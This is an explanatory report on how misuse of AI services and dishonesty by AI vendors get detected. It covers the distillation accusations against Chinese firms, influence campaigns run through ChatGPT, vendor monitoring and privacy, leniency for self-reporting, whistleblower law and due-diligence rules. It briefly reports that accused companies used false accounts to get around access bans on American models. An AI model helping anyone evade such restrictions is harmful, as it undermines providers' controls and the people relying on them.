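Anthropic competes with the companies it accused and supports limits on chip exports to China, so its account needs corroboration, and some exists. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions. Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported that the White House made a broader accusation in April.

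On 8 September the NSA, the FBI and the US cyber security agency CISA named six companies in a joint advisory: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reports the agencies' claim that the six had extracted billions of tokens since 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that the advisory also lists which American models each company targeted and how it disguised its requests.

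Three of the six accused companies were missing from Anthropic's February list. They may have preferred other developers' models or started using Claude later, but Anthropic may also have missed them. According to RANE's *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Companies of Distillation* (2026), the most serious accusations concerned DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. But MiniMax accounted for about four-fifths of the exchanges that Anthropic counted. One developer's logs can evidently give a lopsided picture of who is breaking the rules.

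The advisory is not fully independent confirmation, because Anthropic had been sharing its technical evidence with the authorities and other developers. If the agencies started from the same list of suspicious addresses, a mistake in that list could appear in both accounts.

The Chinese embassy in Washington called the White House's accusation "pure slander", according to PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial-scale campaigns*. It has also said that China takes intellectual property seriously, according to TechRadar's *Extraction and distillation*. In talks in July, however, Chinese officials reportedly defended distillation as a standard technique.

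They are right that the technique is standard, and Anthropic agrees. But that does not address the charge that companies used false accounts to get around a ban on their access. Defending the technique as standard is also hard to reconcile with a flat denial, unless the embassy meant to deny only the scale or the government's involvement.

Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) provides evidence independent of the developers' logs. Its reporters examined more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents, and found increasingly sophisticated ways of training on American models' output. A published paper may describe a small experiment rather than a secret campaign, so the documents are stronger evidence of distillation by Chinese developers in general than of wrongdoing by any one company. Two people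 familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that distillation was one of several reasons for the developers' progress.

A buyer who wants to avoid products made this way has neither the American developer's logs nor the Chinese developer's knowledge of what it trained on. The buyer could ask American developers whether they have identified the vendor's model in a distillation campaign, but those developers have commercial reasons to accuse a rival.

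### Influence campaigns on ChatGPT

Usage data can also expose customers who send few requests but publish the results. According to The Record, OpenAI announced in October 2026 that it had banned accounts connected to Russian and Iranian influence campaigns. OpenAI said the Russian operators had used ChatGPT to forge documents presented as leaks, and had set up a sham research centre in Latin America whose local staff apparently did not know whom they worked for. It said the Iranian operators had posed as seven journalists and placed nearly 100 articles.

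A developer that keeps its customers' conversations is better placed than a newspaper editor to detect fake journalists. The editor sees only a competent article by an unfamiliar freelancer, but the developer can search its records for the same wording and may find that one account wrote articles for several "journalists", along with instructions about whom to attack.

The bans came too late to prevent some of the damage, because officials had already been forced to deny some of the Russian claims. Banned operators can also switch to a downloadable model, which leaves no vendor with conversations to search.

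### Monitoring and customers' privacy

OpenAI and Anthropic could find these customers because they had information about what customers were doing. Many customers have good reasons to object to vendors having this information. A law firm may put a client's confession into a chatbot, and a hospital may send it patients' records. A vendor that reads everything would catch more misuse, but it would also expose these clients' and patients' information to curious employees, hackers and governments with court orders.

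Even accurate monitoring can flag many innocent customers. A vendor might have a million customers, of whom 100 are violators. If its software scans every conversation and flags 90% of the violators and 0.5% of everyone else, it will flag 90 violators and about 5,000 innocent customers. If employees then read the conversations of everyone flagged, more than 98% of the people whose privacy they invade will have done nothing wrong.

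The vendor could look at account information before anyone reads a conversation. It might check whether a flagged customer shares a payment card with other flagged accounts, or gave a false address. If this second check keeps 80% of the violators and only 2% of the innocent, employees would read the conversations of 72 violators and about 100 others. The detection rate falls from 90% to 72%, but the number of innocent customers affected falls by 98%. (These numbers are invented, and the gain would be smaller if the same customers tended to trip both checks.)

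Some prohibited uses are easier than others for a vendor to detect without reading customers' requests. Distillation takes thousands of similar requests, so timing, volume and payment details can reveal it. But if an employer uploads a few recordings of its staff's phone calls each week and asks whose voice sounds angry, its account looks like any other small business's. Only the content of its requests would show that it was breaking the EU's ban on inferring emotions at work.

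Privacy promises can also suit a vendor that would rather not know how customers use its services. Microsoft presents its refusal to open customers' files as a matter of principle, and customers depend on it. Other governments would soon leave, with good reason, if a cloud company read a ministry's files whenever a newspaper made an accusation. But the promise also let Microsoft earn money from Unit 8200 for years without having to find out what it was storing for the unit.

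Contracts could allow a narrower inspection. A vendor and a sensitive customer might agree in advance that a specific, credible allegation gives an independent examiner the right to open a random sample of files. The examiner would report only whether the sample contained the forbidden material. In the case of Unit 8200, a hundred audio files would probably have been enough to tell whether the archive held ordinary civilians' calls.

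A spy agency would almost certainly refuse to sign such a clause, or refuse the inspection when it came, but the vendor can still act on the refusal. Microsoft did something close to this when it told the ministry that its services would be cut off, then invited it to show that its use complied with the terms of service. A rule that suspends service until the customer provides evidence puts the burden of proof on the customer, which knows how it uses the service, much as the American presumption on Xinjiang cotton puts the burden on importers. An innocent customer with real secrets could also lose its service, so the vendor should require more than a rumour before it invokes the rule.

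## Reports from outsiders, penalties and leniency

Even if a vendor refuses to open its files to an examiner, someone who knows what is in them may disclose it. Unaoil's bribes, Delve's audit reports and Unit 8200's recordings all became public after someone passed documents to outsiders. Anti-bribery enforcement has the longest record of how often such reports reach the authorities and what persuades a company to report itself first.

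### How 263 bribery schemes came to light

The OECD's *The Detection of Foreign Bribery* (2017) looked at how 263 schemes that authorities had investigated and concluded between 1999 and June 2017 were first detected. In 2020 the US Justice Department gave rough estimates for the foreign-bribery cases it had resolved since about 2010.

| First source | OECD, 263 schemes | US Justice Department |
|---|---|---|
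| The company reported itself | 22% | 30% |
| Whistleblower | 2% | 20% |
| News media | 2% | 15% |
| Foreign authorities (the US figure includes civil authorities) | 7% | 20% |
| Other sources, such as tax offices and other investigations | 12% | 15% |
| Unknown | 55% | – |

The source is unknown for about 145 of the 263 schemes, partly because published court papers and settlements often omit it. Authorities also avoid discussing whistleblowers to protect them. The OECD identified only five schemes that began with a whistleblower, but the true share could be from 2% to 57%. It is probably well above 2%, since American prosecutors handle a large part of the world's cases and trace about a fifth of theirs to whistleblowers.

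Self-reports are less likely than other sources to be missing from the record, because a company that reported itself wants the credit and its report usually appears in the settlement. Half of the schemes with a known source were self-reported, but that share would probably fall if the sources of the remaining schemes were known.

Counting only concluded cases also overstates the share that begin with self-reports. The OECD's *Trust and corporate liability* (2019) examined 65 cases from five countries, including some that prosecutors had dropped or lost. All nine self-reported cases ended in a sanction, compared with 25% of those that came from the media or campaign groups and 20% of those from whistleblowers. At those rates, if 20 companies reported themselves and journalists accused 80 others, each source would produce 20 sanctions, and a count of sanctions would make the two sources look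 equally common.

The OECD concludes that self-reports are the more reliable source. This is to be expected, since a company normally investigates before it reports itself and often negotiates the outcome. But the samples are tiny (the media's 25% is two cases out of eight), and none of these figures include schemes that nobody noticed, so a high rate of sanctions doesn't imply a high detection rate.

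The 2017 study also found that, among schemes that companies reported themselves, internal audits had alerted the company in 22% of cases, or 24% in the OECD's 2019 account of the same study. Checks before a merger accounted for 7% and internal whistleblowers for 5%. Internal controls and investigations, which might include some screening of agents, accounted for another 7%. The trigger is unknown in about half of the schemes.

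ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), from a professional body for fraud examiners, gives more recent figures for about 2,400 cases of fraud by employees against their own employers. Tips exposed 43% of the frauds and internal audits exposed 15%. Employees gave 55% of the tips, while customers, suppliers and other outsiders gave 34%. Outsiders' tips therefore exposed about 15% of the frauds, roughly as many as internal audits did.

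These employers were victims of the fraud and wanted to hear about it. A company that wins business through bribery may not want to hear reports of the bribery, and an AI vendor that wins a contract by hiding its base model may not want to hear reports of that either. The vendor's victim is the buyer, so the vendor's staff need a way to report to the buyer directly. In the ACFE cases, people who did not use a formal channel most often told their direct supervisor, who at an AI vendor could be the person who chose the forbidden model.

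### When it pays to confess

Leniency means a lighter penalty, or none, for a company that reports itself. Whether a purely calculating company reports itself depends on how likely it thinks the authorities are to find out anyway.

Suppose an AI vendor discovers that its sales staff have been selling call centres a tool that scores employees' emotions, which the EU bans. All the sums here are invented. If an authority finds out by itself, the vendor will pay €10 million. If the vendor reports first, it will pay €4 million. With p as the chance that the authority finds out anyway:

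expected cost of silence = p × €10 million

cost of reporting = €4 million

Reporting is cheaper only if p is above 40%. Evidence from bribery suggests p is often lower. Karpoff, Lee and Martin, in *Foreign Bribery*, studied all 143 American enforcement actions against listed companies from 1978 to May 2013. They estimate that a company paying bribes had a 6.4% chance of getting caught in any given year. If that chance stays the same for five years, the chance of getting caught during that time is 28%. Silence would then cost the vendor €2.8 million on average, less than reporting would, so it would keep quiet.

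Karpoff and colleagues also estimate that bribery was profitable on average, even after allowing for the risk of penalties. Removing the expected profit would have required penalties about eight times as high or a 53% yearly chance of getting caught. These figures are much less certain than they look, because they depend on an estimate of how many companies paid bribes without anyone finding out.

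Now suppose that 20 employees know about the emotion-scoring tool, and each has a 5% chance of telling the authority. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. Silence now costs €6.4 million on average, so the vendor should confess. Real employees influence one another, so the exact figure means little, but a secret is clearly riskier to keep when more people know it. In ten of the 65 cases in the OECD's 2019 study, the authorities had more than one source. The OECD suggests that information from the media and government agencies encourages companies to report themselves, possibly because they fear discovery.

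In April 2016 the United States began a pilot programme that offered companies up to 50% off the bottom of the usual range of fines if they disclosed foreign bribery, co-operated and fixed the problem. Companies that co-operated without having disclosed the bribery could get at most 25%. Prosecutors received 30 disclosures in the programme's 18 months, up from 18 in the previous 18 months. Something else may have caused part of the increase, but a larger number of disclosures is what the discount was expected to produce.

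The Justice Department has since gone further, and a company that reports itself, co-operates fully and repairs the damage can now usually expect to avoid prosecution, though it may have to give up its profits from the crime. In March 2026 the department adopted a single policy of this kind for corporate crime in general. A company can qualify even if a whistleblower has already gone to the department, as long as it reports itself within 120 days of receiving the whistleblower's internal complaint (Jones Day, *DOJ Announces New Corporate Enforcement Policy With Broader Reach*, 2026).

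Whistleblowers also have a financial reason to go to the department. Mondaq's *DOJ Issues First Ever Department Wide Corporate Enforcement Policy* puts the reward at up to 30% of the first $100 million the government recovers through forfeiture. It advises companies to assume that anyone who complains internally has told the department or soon will.

A government can also weaken these incentives by dropping investigations. According to the law firm Paul Weiss, a 2025 review led the Justice Department to drop about half of its open foreign-bribery investigations. If the vendor in the example believed its risk had fallen from 64% to 32%, silence would cost it €3.2 million on average, and the €4 million offer would no longer be attractive.

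Two British bribery cases have given companies mixed signals about reporting themselves, and a lawyer who knew both might reasonably advise a client to wait. The engine maker Rolls-Royce did not report itself, but it avoided a trial by reaching a settlement in 2017 because its later co-operation was exceptional. Skansen Interiors, a small refurbishment firm, reported bribes that its own managers had paid. Prosecutors charged it anyway, and in 2018 a jury convicted it of failing to prevent bribery.

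The EU AI Act sets no fixed reduction in fines for vendors that report their own breaches. Authorities must consider whether the company reported the breach and how well it co-operated, but a vendor can't work out in advance how much reporting would lower its fine. A published scale of reductions would make it easier to decide whether to report.

### Protection for people who report AI companies

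An employee deciding whether to report a breach makes a similar calculation, but risks their career rather than a fine. By late 2026 the EU had the broadest protection for people who report breaches of AI law.

The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, has opened three reporting channels. CADE's *European Commission introduces new channels for reporting AI Act violations* lists a complaint tool for individuals and organisations, a channel for companies that build on general-purpose models, and a whistleblower tool for people who work with AI providers. Whistleblowers receive confirmation within seven working days and learn within 14 whether the office can handle the case, according to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*. Within three months, or six in exceptional cases, the office should tell them what it has done.

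At first the EU's whistleblower tool offered confidentiality but no guaranteed legal protection. The Law Society of Ireland's *EU sets up whistleblower tool for AI Act* quotes the Commission as saying that protection against retaliation for reporting breaches of the AI Act would begin on 2 August 2026. The directive behind that protection also covers contractors and people who work for a company's suppliers, so a data labeller employed by a subcontractor could qualify.

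California's law on the most powerful AI models, which took effect in January 2026, mainly protects whistleblowers whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. A sales engineer who learns that a chatbot runs on a forbidden model would have to rely on the state's general protection for employees who report legal violations.

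No federal law specifically protects AI whistleblowers. Congress was still considering proposals in August 2026, when *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) argued for broader ones. Its main example is Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 and risked losing nearly $2 million in shares by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. The following month, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained that ordinary whistleblower law protects people who report illegal acts, while many of the risks that worried them were legal. In September 2026, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

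The gap is smaller for prohibited practices, because many of them are illegal. But an employee who reports that a vendor has broken a private customer's ban on Chinese models may be reporting only a breach of contract. A buyer can reduce this problem by requiring the vendor by contract not to punish anyone who tells the buyer about a breach, and to release staff from confidentiality agreements that would prevent such reports.

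Several disputes have already arisen:

- A former xAI engineer sued the company in June 2026, claiming that it had illegally fired him for raising safety concerns, according to Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026).
- OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said the reason was discrimination against a male colleague, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues point out how hard it is to prove retaliation in a case like this.
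- The US Department of Veterans Affairs let an employee go after he published data indicating that an AI tool was harming veterans' claims. Santiago (2026), in *Veterans Affairs loses bid to block whistleblower who exposed flawed AI tool*, reports that the department had approved his blog before letting him go.

The last of these is a warning to buyers, because the employee worked for the organisation using the tool, and that organisation should have been glad to learn about the tool's faults.

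### What a false answer costs an AI vendor

A vendor that breaches Article 5 of the EU AI Act risks a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a small or medium-sized company, the limit is whichever is lower. A group with a turnover of €2 billion could pay up to €140 million, and a start-up with a turnover of €3 million up to €210,000. The start-up might reasonably accept that risk to win one large contract.

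These fines are for the prohibited practice. Lying about it is a separate breach only if the vendor misleads an authority or an official certification body, and the maximum fine is then €7.5 million or 1% of turnover. A vendor that lies on a customer's questionnaire faces whatever the contract and national fraud law provide.

The fines have applied since August 2025, and the AI Office and national authorities started enforcing the Act on 2 August 2026 (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). With developers of general-purpose models, the office prefers to start with a "technical compliance dialogue" (WSGR Data Advisor, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026). This may get faster corrections from a co-operative developer, but it also gives a dishonest one time to remove evidence.

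The best-known fines for a practice on the Article 5 list came from older privacy law. In 2024 the Dutch data protection authority fined Clearview AI €30.5 million for its database of scraped faces, after authorities in Italy, Greece and France had fined it €20 million each. Clearview replied that it had no business or customers in the EU and that the Dutch decision was unenforceable. A large fine has little effect on a vendor with no assets or customers within the regulator's reach.

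US law is harder on companies that lie to the government. Under the False Claims Act, a company that knowingly makes a false claim for payment can owe three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each claim. A private person can start the case and usually receives 15% to 30% of what the government recovers. The MORSECORP and Georgia Tech settlements over cybersecurity scores came from lawsuits started by private individuals.

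The act applies to the products a vendor sells as well as to its internal security. In July 2025 the gene-sequencing company Illumina agreed to pay $9.8 million to settle allegations that it had sold federal agencies machines with insecure software while claiming the software met security standards. It did not admit liability. The former employee who brought the case received $1.9 million. The government argued that the claims were false whether or not a hacker had broken in. A vendor that falsely told an agency its chatbot had no Chinese base model could face the same argument even if the chatbot worked well.

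The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) acts against companies that make false statements to the wider market. In December 2024 it accused IntelliVision, which sells facial recognition software, of claiming without adequate evidence that its product was free of racial and gender bias. IntelliVision had also said it trained the software on millions of faces, but according to the FTC it had used pictures of about 100,000 people and generated variations of them. IntelliVision accepted an order not to make such claims again and paid no fine, because the FTC generally can't impose one for a first offence of this type. The case is a rare example of an authority checking what an AI vendor said about its training data.

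In October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible breaches of consumer protection law. CBS News reported that the FTC wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, and Axios reported that it later demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives. The subpoenas let the FTC compare the companies' public statements with internal records that few buyers could obtain. They don't establish that either company did anything wrong.

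Losing customers could cost a vendor more than any of these penalties. Karpoff and colleagues found that companies caught only for bribery lost about 2.6% of their share value, with no noticeable damage to their dealings with customers and suppliers. Companies that also faced charges of financial fraud lost 33.1%, over half of it through damage to their reputation. Bribery mainly harms people other than the company's customers and investors, while accounting fraud deceives its investors. By that logic, if customers find out that a vendor lied to them, it may lose more business than a vendor whose product harms strangers.

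### What a careless buyer risks

Buyers can break the law too. In 2021 Sweden's privacy regulator fined the national police 2.5 million kronor because officers had used Clearview without authorisation. Under the AI Act, an employer that uses a banned emotion-scoring tool itself breaches Article 5, whatever the vendor wrote on a questionnaire. The employer might be able to use the vendor's answers to show that it was not negligent and argue for a smaller fine.

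A company that resells AI to the US government could be liable under the False Claims Act if it repeats a supplier's implausible answer without checking it, even if it never learned that the answer was false. The Act defines "knowingly" to include deliberate ignorance and reckless disregard of the truth.

Other laws punish companies for failing to investigate their suppliers, and France passed the first broad one in 2017. Its vigilance law applies to companies with at least 5,000 employees in France or 10,000 worldwide. They must publish and carry out a plan that ranks their risks, assesses suppliers, sets up a warning channel and tracks results. Unions, campaign groups and others can ask a court to enforce the law, and victims can claim damages. France's Constitutional Council struck out the law's fine as too vague.

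The first judgment on the substance of a plan came in December 2023, against the postal group La Poste. A union had sued after finding undocumented workers at subcontractors. The court ordered La Poste to map its risks more precisely, base its supplier assessments on that map, and improve its warning channel and monitoring. It refused to order the specific protective measures the union wanted, and an appeal court upheld the judgment in 2025. The workers had already been found before the case began, so the union mainly won a better plan.

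Germany instead relies on a regulator to enforce its supply-chain act, which has applied since 2023 and now covers companies with at least 1,000 employees in the country. The regulator can fine the largest companies up to 2% of their turnover. Covered companies must examine their direct suppliers regularly, but need to examine indirect ones only when they have specific indications of a breach. The act therefore depends heavily on outsiders to report breaches further up the chain.

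A strike in 2023 showed how outsiders can supply that information. Lorry drivers, many of them from Georgia and Uzbekistan, stopped work at a motorway service area near Darmstadt because a Polish haulier had not paid them. The German regulator then questioned companies whose goods the haulier had carried. The strike had exposed the problem, and the act gave the regulator a reason to pursue the haulier's customers. In 2025 the German government proposed to abolish companies' yearly reports under the act and to reserve fines for serious breaches.

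In early 2026 the EU also narrowed its due diligence directive, before any company had to comply. The directive will now apply from July 2029 to companies with more than 5,000 employees and a turnover above €1.5 billion, up from 1,000 employees and €450 million. It will also limit the information that companies can demand from smaller business partners, which should reduce the number of questionnaires. Since questionnaires detect so few determined violators, sending fewer of them may not weaken detection much.

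Dropping the directive's common rule on civil liability could weaken detection more. The original text would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence to victims who sued. Victims will now depend on national law, which varies.

Even the original directive would have done little about misuse by an AI vendor's customers. Besides a company's suppliers, it mainly covers the distribution, transport and storage of products, so it does not cover what a spy agency does with cloud storage.

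### Paperwork or real checks

Critics of liability argue that it makes companies collect documents to protect themselves. A manager can't know which of 200 suppliers will cause a scandal, but can make sure that every file contains a signed form. If a court asks what the company did, 200 forms look better than ten thorough investigations and 190 empty files. The company may even avoid looking closely at its suppliers, because a warning on file would prove that it knew about a problem.

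Substantial evidence supports this, including the La Poste judgment, the inconclusive conflict-minerals reports and the note Foster Wheeler's staff removed from an agent's form.

Supporters of liability answer that without it companies often don't check at all, and that a serious threat, such as the US presumption that Xinjiang cotton is made with forced labor, changes what they buy as well as their paperwork. Courts can also look beyond a company's paperwork to the controls themselves. In the Skansen case, the company argued that a firm of about 30 people in a single office did not need elaborate controls. It pointed to its general policies on honesty and its checks on payments, but the jury did not accept that these were adequate.

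Both sides describe real behaviour, and how companies respond depends largely on what the law punishes. A company that can be fined for a missing document will produce the document. The risk of losing its goods, or of being penalised for the violation itself, gives a company a reason to check whether the document is true, but also a reason to hide what it finds. Laws that impose this second kind of liability therefore need to offer lower penalties to companies that come forward.

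For AI, a regulator could fine any buyer that used a prohibited product, then cut the fine sharply if the buyer had tested the product independently and reported the breach within, say, 30 days. Completing a questionnaire would not by itself reduce the fine. A council with 200 vendors would then do better to spend its budget testing the ten riskiest products than sending every vendor a longer questionnaire. Small buyers would need to share tests or have a lower cap on fines, because otherwise they might stop buying from new vendors.
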